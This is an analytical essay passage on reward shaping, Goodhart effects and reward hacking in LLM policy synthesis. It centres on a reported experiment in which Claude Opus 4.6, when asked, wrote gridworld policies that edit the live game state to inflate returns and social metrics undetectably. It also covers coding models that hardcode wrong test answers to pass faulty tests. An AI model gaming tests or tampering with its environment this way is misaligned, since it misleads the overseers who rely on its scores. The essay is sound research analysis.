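Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that lack a particular form. To get this form, the designer gives each state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, such as its closeness to the goal, and pays only for differences in potential. In Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ appears as

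$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. Over $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The total added reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a loop adds exactly zero, because returning to the start cancels whatever the agent gained along the way. Ng and colleagues proved that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They also proved that this form is necessary, since any other added reward can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

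The guarantee is weaker with several agents. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach, because the extra reward affects what they try while learning. A good potential can lead a group to a better equilibrium that already exists, but it cannot create a new one. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual betrayal is still the only equilibrium after shaping.

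These results show how to add a reward as a hint without changing which policy is best. Someone who adds equality to the agents' rewards usually wants a different policy to become the best one, so the guarantee doesn't help. Gallego's Q-learner shows how designers mix hints with changes to the objective. Its reward was half the agent's own and half the group's average, minus a penalty for firing the beam, with a bonus for cleaning in Cleanup. It still ended with negative efficiency there, which Gallego attributes to the difficulty of connecting a shot at the river with apples that grow later. A cleaning bonus can also make cleaning worthwhile for its own sake, unless it has the potential-based form.

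### Reward hacking within a prompt

The shaping theorems concern agents whose policies change through training. In policy synthesis, the language model's weights stay fixed, but the contents of its prompt can cause a similar problem. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking during training from reward hacking during use, when a model adapts its output to feedback that accumulates in its context.

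This is usually called in-context reward hacking, and research on it dates back to 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues and by McKee-Reid and colleagues. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a product of iterative self-improvement, in which a model exploits vague or noisy feedback and drifts from the behaviour its designers wanted.

How far the model drifts depends partly on which outputs the loop keeps. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) proposes keeping only high-scoring answers in the context for later attempts. It notes as a limitation that, if the scoring is faulty, answers that exploit the fault will stay in the context and pull later answers in the same direction. Gallego's original loop does not select for such exploits, because it passes on the latest program whatever its score. The follow-up does, because its coding agent always builds on the highest-scoring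 version so far.

Chen and colleagues tested a loop much like Gallego's. A model writes a program to solve a coding problem, the software runs the program on a set of tests and returns one that the program failed, and the model revises the program. The researchers inserted tests with wrong answers. In one example, the model's first program was correct and passed all sixteen hidden tests, but it failed two of the four visible tests because their answers were wrong. After seeing one of these failures, the model changed its program to pass the faulty test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests.

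Both open and proprietary models gave up correct programs in this way, sometimes by hardcoding the wrong answer. None of them could alter the tests. "Hacking" may be too strong a word, since the models may simply have relied too heavily on the feedback, but as with a deliberate exploit, the visible score goes up and the program gets worse. Training on examples that included wrong tests made the models more robust, though Chen and colleagues still call the remaining problem "non-negligible".

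## What happened when a program could edit the game

Programs in Gallego's games could alter what their scores depended on, whereas the coding models that gave up correct programs could not alter the tests that misled them. At every step, the software gives each program the live game rather than a copy of its state, so anything the program changes carries over to the next step. This kind of change is an *environment edit*, a direct change to the state that none of the game's permitted actions could make.

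To see whether a language model could exploit this access, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the environment and write policies that hack the reward. It wrote five, with no guidance beyond the initial request.

### The five exploits

All five exploits ran in Cleanup, with the same map, ten agents and 1,000 steps as the experiments with honest programs. Agent 0 ran the exploit and the other nine ran an ordinary program.

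Two of the five exploits change the agents' state. In one, agent 0 moves itself onto apples without walking to them. In the other, it disables its rivals by making their time-outs endless. Two more bypass the process that makes apples grow, either by removing all the waste from the river at every step or by making apples appear at every step. The fifth is a combination of these exploits.

None of the four edits changes the rewards. Agent 0 still gets +1 only when it picks an apple, and it can pick at most one per step, so it can earn at most 1,000 per episode.

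Gallego tested the exploits with two kinds of co-players. The simple harvesters run the hand-written baseline program, which never fires or cleans. The optimised cooperators run a better program that keeps the river clean. The table gives agent 0's return.

| Edit by agent 0 | Among simple harvesters | Among optimised cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 17 | 104 |
| Moves itself onto apples | 34 | 1,000 |
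| Disables rivals | 103 | 103 |
| Removes all waste | 765 | 765 |
| Creates apples | 999 | 999 |
| Combined | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The paper also expresses these returns as multiples of the baseline. Agent 0 earns 999 points by creating apples in either group, which is a 59-fold gain among simple harvesters and a 9.6-fold gain among cooperators. The multiples differ only because agent 0's baseline return was much lower among simple harvesters.

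### How the other agents affect the gain

Jumping directly onto apples saves an agent the walk, but this helps only if there are apples to reach. Simple harvesters never clean, so the ten of them have only about 100 apples to share, nearly all of which are on the trees at the start. An agent that can jump to any apple will reach these before the others do, but they soon run out.

The simple harvesters' sustainability score of 16.4 means that their average collection time was about 16 steps. If they picked apples at an even pace until the trees were bare, the supply lasted only about 33 steps. An agent that picked one apple at every step until then would finish with about 33 apples, and Agent 0 finished with 34.

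When the other agents cooperate, they keep the river clean and the orchard does not run out of apples, so agent 0 jumps to a ripe one at every one of the 1,000 steps. Agents in Cleanup can already gain by free-riding, but under the normal rules a free-rider has to cross the orchard to reach each apple, and another agent often gets there first. This edit benefits agent 0 more when the others take better care of the river.

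Agent 0 scores 103 points after disabling the other nine agents, whether they are simple harvesters or cooperators. Among simple harvesters this is a large gain, because agent 0 has the starting stock to itself and collects about as much as all ten agents would otherwise have shared. When the others are cooperators, the score is one point lower than if agent 0 had made no edit, because disabling them also stops the cleaning and leaves agent 0 with only the starting stock and a polluted river.

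Removing waste and creating apples earned agent 0 exactly the same amount whichever kind of agents it played with, probably because these edits replace the cooperators' work. If the river is always clean, or apples appear however dirty it is, agent 0 doesn't need anyone else to clean.

Gallego concludes that edits to the game's dynamics are "dramatically more powerful" than edits to the agents' situation. That holds among simple harvesters, where edits to the dynamics earned 765 or more and edits to the agents' situation earned at most 103. Among cooperators, however, moving onto apples earned 1,000, while removing all the waste earned 765. How much an edit gains depends on what limits the harvest, and when other agents keep the orchard productive, the limit is the time it takes to reach the apples.

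### Why the group's scores went up

The most important result for social metrics came when agent 0 created apples among nine simple harvesters. The group's efficiency was 5.99 and its sustainability was 500.5. The next table compares these figures with those for the same harvesters without any edit, and with those for the honest programs that had the highest average efficiency in Cleanup in the same paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those programs with dense feedback. The equality range in the last row is calculated from the published figures, as explained below.

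| Group in Cleanup | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simple harvesters | 0.10 | 0.61 | 16.4 |
| Gemini's honest programs | 2.75 | 0.54 | 432.6 |
| Nine simple harvesters and one agent creating apples | 5.99 | 0.60 to 0.93 | 500.5 |

An efficiency of 5.99 is higher than that of any program in the paper that didn't manipulate the game. The best single runs of those programs reached 3.49 in Cleanup and 4.65 in Gathering. The redesigned loops in Gallego's follow-up raised the best Cleanup average to 3.20, still little more than half of 5.99.

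Gallego says that the group's sustainability score of 500.5 was also higher than that of every program a language model wrote for the main experiments, but in his own results, Gemini's programs averaged 502.7 in Gathering with dense feedback, and at least one sparse-feedback run in Cleanup reached 503. The group's score is the highest only when compared with averages in Cleanup. These small differences mean very little, since a steady harvest scores about 500 and is easy to achieve when apples appear at every step.

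According to the published figures, five-sixths of the harvest went to the nine agents that had kept to the rules. An efficiency of 5.99 over 1,000 steps is a total return of 5,990. Agent 0 earned 999 of this, which leaves 4,991 for the other nine, or about 555 each. A simple harvester earns about ten in an unedited game.

Gallego does not report equality for this group, but the same numbers limit what it can have been. Equality is highest if the nine harvesters all earned the same amount. The only gaps are then between agent 0 and each of the others, and

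$$E_{\max} = 1 - \frac{2 \times 9 \times (999 - 554.6)}{2 \times 10 \times 5990} \approx 0.93 .$$

This is an upper bound. If the harvesters' returns differed from one another, as they almost certainly did, equality was lower.

Equality also has a lower bound, of about 0.60. Simple harvesters never fire either beam, so none of them can finish below zero, and none can earn more than 1,000 points. Within those limits, the most unequal way to divide 5,990 points is for six agents to have about 1,000 each and four to have nothing. Even then, equality is higher than the 0.54 that Gemini's honest programs averaged. An observer who watched equality to check that efficiency was not rising at some agents' expense would have seen nothing alarming.

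An equality of 0.93 would look like a sign of good cooperation to anyone who did not know about the edit, although some programs that did not edit the game score higher. These include the programs Gemini wrote when Gallego's follow-up optimized for the worst-off agent.

The agents barely cooperated. The simple harvesters never clean the river, and agent 0 earned a point at almost every step, which left it almost no time to clean. The ten agents can have spent only a handful of the episode's 10,000 turns on cleaning, yet their efficiency was more than twice the average of the best honest programs.

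Leaving out the social metrics would not have avoided the problem either. Sparse feedback would give a model an average return of 599, compared with 275 for Gemini's honest programs. Dense feedback would add sustainability and equality scores, of which the first also looks excellent and the second at least acceptable.

Claude Opus 4.6 was looking for ways to increase one agent's reward, and nobody was trying to raise the social metrics. The rest of the group gained because any agent could pick the apples the model created. Gallego worries about the reverse case, in which a model optimising the metrics comes to treat an edit like this as a "legitimate" strategy. The experiment shows that such an edit would raise the metrics, but it does not test whether a model optimising them would make one.

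### Edits that help everyone and edits that harm rivals

Among simple harvesters, disabling rivals and creating apples both increase agent 0's return several times over, but they should affect the social metrics very differently. Gallego does not report the metrics for disabled rivals, though they can be roughly estimated from the formulas.

Suppose agent 0 disables the other nine at the first step and picks 103 apples alone. Peace falls from 10 to about 1, and equality falls from 0.61 to 0.1, its minimum when no return is negative. Efficiency stays at about 0.10 because one agent now picks roughly as many apples as all ten did before, so someone who looked only at efficiency would not notice that nine agents had been disabled.

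This edit shows up in the peace metric only if the software computes peace from the formula. The language model's prompt defines peace more loosely, as the number of agents not involved in beam attacks. Agent 0 disables its rivals without firing a beam, so under that definition peace could stay at 10 with nine agents disabled.

Moving onto apples is harder to detect. Among simple harvesters, it removes no agents from play and adds little or nothing to the total harvest. Agent 0 gets about a third of the apples instead of about a sixth. Equality among simple harvesters is only 0.61 without an edit, so one agent's larger share might look like the result of a good starting position. Among cooperators, the edit should be easier to detect because one agent earns 1,000 points. Its effect on the group's total would depend on how many of those apples the others would have picked.

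Creating apples takes nobody out of play and gives every agent more to eat. Removing all the waste is similar, and Gallego says it also improves the metrics but gives no figures for the group. His claim in the conclusion that the most powerful attacks "improve all measured social metrics" is too strong. Simple harvesters never fire, so their peace score starts at its maximum of 10 and cannot rise. It is unclear whether equality rose, because its possible range of 0.60 to 0.93 begins just below the harvesters' original score.

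The difference between these edits would matter even more in the synthesis loop, where all ten agents run the same program. If all ten jumped onto apples and never cleaned, they would finish the starting stock within a few dozen steps and earn about ten points each, no more than simple harvesters. If they all tried to disable one another, few or none would remain in play, and any that did would have only the starting stock to harvest, so this program would not score well either. If all ten created apples, each might pick one at almost every step, and efficiency could approach its limit of 10.

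A loop that scores programs by self-play would therefore tend to discard edits that exploit other agents and keep edits that make the whole group richer, which are the hardest to detect with social metrics. This prediction follows from the rules of the game. The published test had only one editing agent, so it does not show what would happen with ten.

### How much the test can support

The test shows that editing the environment can raise a group's efficiency far above what honest programs achieved, with almost no cooperation. Gallego gives single figures for the edited games, without ranges or the number of runs, so their precision is unclear. But chance is very unlikely to explain the rise in efficiency from 0.10 to 5.99, which is about sixty-fold.

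The results for optimised cooperators are harder to interpret because Gallego does not identify the program they ran. Agent 0's baseline of 104 is low compared with the average return of 275 under Gemini's programs. The cooperators may have used a weaker program, or agent 0 may have been a cleaner, since at least one of the honest programs sends the lowest-numbered agents to clean first. If it was a cleaner, part of its gain from moving onto apples came from no longer having to clean. Unlike the return of 1,000, the 9.6-fold increase therefore depends on this unexplained baseline.

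A single author, Gallego, ran the test in one small gridworld with one editing agent. He explicitly asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find exploits, so the test shows what a model can do on request but gives little evidence of what it would do otherwise. Gallego writes that "the same models used for cooperative policy synthesis" can discover exploits, but he did not show this, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the honest programs and Opus wrote the exploits. Sonnet and Gemini may well be able to find such edits too, but he did not ask them to.

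### The paper's two versions

The test is much less prominent in the current version of the paper than in the first. The first version, *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, refers to it in the title and abstract, lists it among four contributions and gives it its own section. The discussion calls language models' ability to find both cooperative strategies and exploits the "central challenge" for using policy synthesis outside controlled experiments.

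In the revision, Gallego changed the title to *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Dense Feedback for LLM Policy Synthesis in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The new abstract states that social metrics help a model to coordinate ten agents, and adds feedback aliasing as the explanation. It does not mention the exploits, which showed that a program with access to the live game can raise the same metrics without coordination. The adversarial test is now in an appendix. Its table has the same figures as before, and the text still includes the mistaken claim about sustainability.

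The change does not withdraw or weaken the result. The International Conference on Machine Learning, a major conference in the field, lists the paper under its new title on its website. The listing alone does not show whether the paper appeared in the main conference or at a workshop.

Nobody appears to have replicated the test independently. Gallego's follow-up does not repeat the edits, and he kept the code checker out of the coding agent's reach to prevent reward hacking. He leaves for future work the question of whether a coding agent given an adversarial objective would redesign the loop to exploit the score.

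## Which kinds of Goodhart effect are at work

Gallego describes the apple-making edit as a "Goodharting" risk but does not say which kind of Goodhart effect he means. The kind matters because different causes need different responses. More test episodes will correct a high score that came from luck, but a program that scored well by writing apples into the game will score just as well in every further episode.

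### From cleaning to the score

In an unedited game of Cleanup, a chain of causes makes efficiency evidence of cooperation:

cleaning → less waste in the river → regrowth → ripe apples → picking → returns → efficiency

When agents fire the cleaning beam less often, the river gets dirtier, fewer apples grow and returns fall, unless too many agents are already cleaning. Each of Gallego's four basic edits sets one part of the game's state directly, so that part no longer depends on whatever would normally have produced it.

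| Edit by agent 0 | What it sets directly | What it makes unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Removes all waste | The river | Cleaning |
| Creates apples | The list of ripe apples | Cleaning, a clean river and regrowth |
| Moves itself onto apples | Its own position | Walking to apples |
| Disables rivals | The rivals' time-out timers | Hitting rivals with the penalty beam |

Removing waste and creating apples both break the link between cleaning and efficiency. Moving onto apples preserves that link, which is why agent 0 gained so little from that edit when nobody cleaned. Disabling rivals also preserves it, but removes the agents that might have cleaned. None of the edits changes how picks become returns or how returns become efficiency.

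### The four variants in Cleanup

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by what separates the proxy from the goal. In a *regressional* effect, the proxy $M$ is the goal $G$ plus some noise $X$, so anyone who selects high values of $M$ also selects lucky noise. If $G$ and $X$ follow independent normal distributions with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, m .$$

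With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a score of 4 predicts a goal value of 2, and the other 2 is error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because every inexact metric contains some error. It is also fairly harmless here, since a score of 6 still predicts a better outcome than a score of 4.

In Cleanup, the noise comes from the random seeds, which may happen to suit one program better than another. Gallego's follow-up study found that the programs its loop kept had benefited slightly from lucky seeds, but far too little to explain the apple-maker's score.

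An *extremal* effect occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The observer's model may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the system may work differently in the new range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows.

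Cleanup can produce an extremal effect without any cheating. Suppose an observer measured cooperation by counting shots of the cleaning beam. According to Gallego, the group's total reward rises with the number of cleaners up to a peak and then falls. An observer who had seen only groups that clean too little would find the count an excellent proxy. Beyond the peak, each extra shot lowers the group's total reward. The programs by Gemma that fired the cleaning beam at every step would have had the highest possible count, but their efficiency was −10.

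The apple-maker's group also scored in a range that honest play never reached, but the extreme score is a by-product of the edit. Agent 0 could create fewer apples and bring the group's efficiency down to the average for Gemini's honest programs while the river stayed dirty, and the score would be just as misleading.

An intervention broke the relationship, which makes the effect *causal*. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the regulator acts on the system instead of only selecting among its states, and the action changes how the metric depends on the goal. The regulator might act on a shared cause of both, as when a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills and two tests then correlate less than before. It might set the metric itself, as when a teacher alters the grades. Or it might set a variable that lies between the goal and the metric. The two then become independent, and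 the metric can rise while the goal stays the same.

Creating apples is an intervention on an intermediate variable. After the edit, the number of ripe apples depends on how many apples agent 0 creates instead of how much the agents have cleaned. Removing all the waste has the same effect but intervenes one step earlier in the causal chain. None of the five exploits set the metric itself, which would mean overwriting the returns or the efficiency figure.

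Manheim and Garrabrant, however, reserve the causal category for interventions by the regulator. If the teacher who alters grades is an agent under assessment, they count the case as *adversarial*. An effect is adversarial when an agent with goals different from the regulator's brings it about, and it can work through any of the other mechanisms. Agent 0 is such an agent, so under their scheme its edit is an adversarial effect that works through the causal mechanism.

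In one of their adversarial models, named after Campbell's law, an agent uses a regulator's selection for its own ends. The regulator's metric is $M_R = G_R + X$, its goal plus some other factor. The agent knows this and filters the available states by $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, its own goal multiplied by the same factor.

Suppose an author submits programs to an observer, who will keep the most efficient. Let $X$ be +1 if a program creates apples and −1 if it does not, and let $G_A$ be +1 if the program favours agent 0 and −1 if it does not. When all four combinations are equally common, selecting for efficiency tends to keep programs that create apples, but only half of those favour agent 0. If the author instead submits only programs for which $G_A \cdot X = 1$, each program either creates apples and favours agent 0 or does neither, so selecting for efficiency also selects for favouring agent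 0.

The *cobra effect* is the version in which an incentive prompts the agent to act. Its name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the model, the agent finds and changes another cause of the metric that was previously unobserved or constant. The direct creation of apples was such a cause, constant at zero while agents could act only through the nine actions in the rules.

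Neither model fits this case perfectly, still. In both models, the agent knows the regulator's metric, and in the cobra effect it has an incentive to raise that metric. Claude Opus 4.6, however, aimed its edits only at agent 0's return.

### Failures that need several agents

Manheim and Garrabrant's models have one regulator and at most one opponent. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extends them to systems in which many agents optimise at once. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could do well harms its own outcome because of what others do, even if nobody intends it. He lists five modes of multi-agent failure.

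*Accidental steering* occurs when several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one of Manheim's models, each agent $i$ controls a number $x_i$, which is also its metric, while its goal depends on the sum:

$$G_i = \begin{cases} a + \sum_j x_j & \text{if } \sum_j x_j \leq T, \\ a - \sum_j x_j & \text{if } \sum_j x_j > T. \end{cases}$$

Suppose there are ten agents and the threshold is $T = 100$. If each agent adds 9, the sum is 90 and every agent's goal is $a + 90$. If each adds 11, the sum is 110 and the goal drops to $a - 110$. Each agent's own metric has risen by 2, while its goal has fallen by 200. No agent could have caused the collapse alone, because 11 is far below the threshold. Each agent sees only its own number, so none can tell that the group is close to the threshold. Manheim gives the example of fishing fleets in separate regions,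 each of which can see only its local catch until the whole fish population collapses.

Ordinary play in Cleanup has a similar structure. One agent that neglects the river does little damage, but ten can stop regrowth altogether. The edits do not fit this mode, because a single agent makes them deliberately.

*Coordination failure* occurs when agents with compatible goals get in one another's way. Manheim's example is scientists who put so much effort into competing for grants that less research gets done. Two agents in Gathering that set off for the same apple are a small example. Coordination failure has little to do with the edits either.

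In *adversarial optimisation*, an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model of how others can influence the system. Manheim gives the example of Enron, an energy company. Some electricity markets set prices with a known optimisation procedure, and a power plant's owner could schedule maintenance so that the procedure produced prices in its favour. Agent 0 does much the same when it moves onto apples among optimised cooperators. The cooperators lose reward with every cleaning shot and count on a share of the apples that grow, but agent 0 takes the apples faster than any rule-abiding competitor could.

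*Input spoofing and filtering* means feeding a victim false evidence or hiding true evidence, for example with fake product reviews. In financial markets, Manheim classes posting orders and quickly cancelling them as spoofing, but making real trades to mislead others as adversarial optimisation. Created apples are closer to the real trades, even if they seem to be false evidence of a clean river, because agents do pick them and earn points for them.

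In the fifth mode, *goal co-option*, an opponent controls the system the victim runs or relies on. The opponent might change the victim's reward function, intercept its output or alter its data. Agent 0 has this kind of access because it can write to the game that all ten agents share. Disabling rivals is closest to what Manheim describes, because the other nine programs keep choosing actions but the game no longer carries them out. Manheim remarks that an insecure computer system can be a tempting target because attacking it may take far less effort than fooling the agents that run on it. Similarly, creating an apple takes an agent far less effort than cleaning a river.

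His definition does not easily fit the edit that matters most for social metrics, in which agent 0 creates apples. This edit raises the scores of the nine simple harvesters from about ten points each to about 555. No agent in the game harms its own outcome, so by the definition there is no multi-agent failure. The edit counts as one only if the observer is also an agent, with the goal of finding cooperative programs. In that case, agent 0's edit causes the observer to keep a program that does not cooperate.

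### Tampering with a reward function's inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) helps us ask precisely whether agent 0 corrupted a measurement. It describes an agent that receives reward from an *implemented reward function*, usually a computer program that turns information about the environment into a number. The agent can tamper with the function itself or with the information that goes into it.

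Their running example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. It gains a point for each diamond there and loses one for each rock. In the version with a changeable reward function, two tiles store the values of a rock and a diamond, and stepping on a tile flips its value between −1 and +1. The function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake, and the agent could get it corrected by visiting the user. An agent that maximises its reward instead sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

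In the version where the agent tampers with its inputs, the reward function never changes. It counts the diamonds that the agent observes in the goal area, and the agent can see only four tiles. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view. The agent gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

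Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to a reward. In the version with fake diamonds, two such paths matter:

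$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^{O}_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 .$$

Here $A_1$ is the agent's action, $S_2$ the resulting state, $O_2$ the observation that enters the reward function and $R_2$ the reward. $\Theta^{O}_2$ describes how the observation depends on the parts of the state that matter for the task. The designer wants the agent to earn reward through $S_2$, by moving diamonds, but the agent may also earn it through $\Theta^{O}_2$, by changing what a given state looks like. Everitt and colleagues call this *input tampering* when the agent pushes the relationship between state and observation beyond its intended range. The diagram alone can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one variable may depend on another.

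Under the diagram, the answer for Cleanup depends on which features matter for the task. If the task is to harvest apples, the ripe apples belong to $S_2$. Agent 0 changed the state and the reward function received the actual state, so there was no input tampering. If the task is to keep the orchard productive by cleaning the river, the apples act as an observation of how well the agents have done this, and agent 0 changed what that observation depends on.

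In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues loosely define the relationship between feature and input by how intervening on the feature would affect the input. This definition suggests a test for input tampering. In the unedited game with simple harvesters, forcing some agents to clean would produce more apples and change the returns. When agent 0 already creates apples at every step, more cleaning would add few or none. By this test, the edit is input tampering with respect to cleaning but not with respect to apples, since taking apples off the trees would lower the returns in both games.

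### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

A sceptic can object that nothing went wrong with the metric. Efficiency is the total reward per step, and the agents did earn 5,990 points in 1,000 steps, so 5.99 is correct. On this view, the problem is one of security, because Agent 0 broke the rules of the game. Few people would blame the scoring system if a chess player moved the pieces while the opponent was out of the room.

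Everitt and colleagues partly support this view. They note that an agent can earn unintended reward without any input tampering by going to states that the reward function scores highly but the designer did not have in mind. On this reading, efficiency has always given a high score to an orchard full of apples, wherever they came from, and agent 0 found a new way to fill the orchard.

Researchers compute efficiency in Cleanup to learn whether agents will do costly work for one another when apples are scarce, and the harvest is a proxy for that. They don't need the apples themselves, since they could have as many as they liked by changing a line of code. Gallego takes this view when he says that such edits violate the game's "intended mechanics".

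Campbell's examples show that a metric can be counted accurately and still suffer a Goodhart effect. When the contractors in Texarkana taught pupils the answers to test items, the pupils answered more questions correctly. Their scores counted those answers accurately but were no longer good evidence of what the pupils could do. A Goodhart effect can also involve breaking the rules, since Campbell's police officers were presumably not supposed to leave complaints unrecorded. Even the chess player's wins stop being a good measure of skill if the organisers use them to choose a team and never notice the cheating.

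The answer therefore depends on the goal. The owner of a real orchard who wanted only fruit would welcome a machine that created apples, because for that owner the proxy and the goal are the same, but a researcher studying cooperation would discard the run. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about changes to a reward function. Nobody can tell from a formal description of the environment that tampering has occurred until someone specifies which part of it counts as the reward function and which conditions the designer assumed.

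The researcher finds the reply convincing about the proxy but thinks it doesn't quite establish Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote about pressure "for control purposes", and Strathern about a measure that "becomes a target". In Gallego's test, nobody selected programs by efficiency or asked for high efficiency. The test shows that an edit can separate efficiency from cooperation. Goodhart's law predicts that optimising efficiency would lead to such a separation, but this prediction hasn't been tested for edits of this kind.

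*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proposes a different boundary, which it offers as conjecture. In a "Goodhart regime", the evaluation is fixed and the agent shifts its effort towards what the evaluation covers. In a "Campbell regime", the agent also uses some of its resources to reduce what the evaluation covers, by producing work that is harder to assess. Better evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime but may be self-defeating in the Campbell regime, where a capable agent can degrade the evaluation faster than anyone improves it.

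The apple edit does not fit either regime well. The formulas stayed fixed, and agent 0 did not try to make its behaviour hard to assess. Yet a single edit to the list of ripe apples had the side effect of making efficiency less informative about cleaning, which is the kind of loss the Campbell regime describes.

### How much optimisation a proxy can bear

Several mathematical results describe when optimising a proxy further stops helping and when it starts to do harm. All of them assume a fixed distribution of candidates or a fixed set of possible policies, so applying them to agents that edit their environment requires an extra inference.

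El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation as the regressional variant, $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the proxy $M$ and the goal $G$. They keep only the candidates with the highest values of $M$ and ask whether $M$ and $G$ still correlate among them. They call the Goodhart effect *weak* if the correlation falls to zero as selection gets stricter, which makes more selection useless, and *strong* if the correlation turns negative, which makes more selection harmful.

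The answer depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare extremely fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law, where doubling a value might make it sixteen times rarer, however large it already is. When goal and discrepancy are independent and both normal, the correlation falls to zero, but very slowly. When the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative.

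A small calculation with their formula shows why. Suppose that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, that the discrepancy follows the power law just described, and that only candidates with $M \geq 10$ pass. Under this power law, discrepancies above any given size average a third more than that size. A candidate with $G = 0$ needs a discrepancy of at least 10 to pass, so passing candidates with $G = 0$ score about 13.3 on average. A candidate with $G = 1$ needs a discrepancy of at least 9, and those average 12, so passing candidates with $G = 1$ score 13 on average, which is lower than the average for the worse candidates.

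In this model, even when the effect is strong, extremely strict selection only lowers the expected goal to what a random choice would give. Results can get much worse if the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has the heaviest tails for bad candidates, and the expected goal falls without limit as the proxy rises.

A proxy can correlate strongly with the goal and still be safe only for weak selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with heavy tails, a correlation of 0.9 is high enough to select roughly the top half of the candidates, but no fewer. A correlation of 0.99 is high enough to select the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require 0.99995. With normal distributions, their rough rule implies that a correlation of 0.99 would be high enough to select about one candidate in fifty billion.

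These results assume that goal and discrepancy are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption in two cases. If both quantities are normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and the goal has the larger variance, then for high thresholds $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m .$$

The expected goal keeps rising with the threshold even though the correlation between the goal and the proxy goes to zero, a combination called *benign*. With variances of 2 and 1, raising the threshold by one point adds about 0.67 to the expected goal when the covariance is zero, 0.63 when it is 0.5 and 0.75 when it is −0.5.

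In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the goal has a light tail, the discrepancy has a heavy one, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. The expected goal then shrinks to zero, its lowest possible value, as the threshold rises. The expected goal shrinks faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, so how the discrepancy depends on the goal can matter as much as how heavy its tail is. Majka and El-Mhamdi did not consider malicious or adversarial players.

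None of this applies directly to Cleanup, where efficiency cannot exceed 10 and so has no infinite tail, but a rare edit can presumably act much like a heavy tail. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 candidate programs are honest, with efficiencies below 3.5, and the other creates apples and scores higher. Efficiency and cleaning might correlate well across the whole set. The top 10% would then contain 99 honest programs and the one that creates apples, but selecting only the most efficient program would yield the one that creates apples.

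If a model writes such edits on purpose, they need not be rare. An agent then chooses the discrepancy, so its distribution in past programs is little help in predicting its size in the next one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss algorithms that change their own environment, but they call that part of their argument somewhat speculative because their theorems do not cover it. In a simulation, a recommendation algorithm shapes its user's tastes, and the proxy underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the best proxy score reached a goal value of only 986, while another setting reached 56,539. The algorithm acted on its user as it was built to, without any tampering.

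*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that the strong effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out, and nobody can measure its tail in advance to know where optimisation should stop. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but weaker evidence that the tail is heavy. In Gallego's main experiments, refining the programs for reward raised average efficiency, equality and sustainability together.

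### The geometric account

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy too far lowers the true reward. They generated small environments at random, including grids, trees and random networks of states. For each, they drew a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended up below an earlier peak. That share depends heavily on how they built the proxies, so it is not an estimate for the metrics people use in practice.

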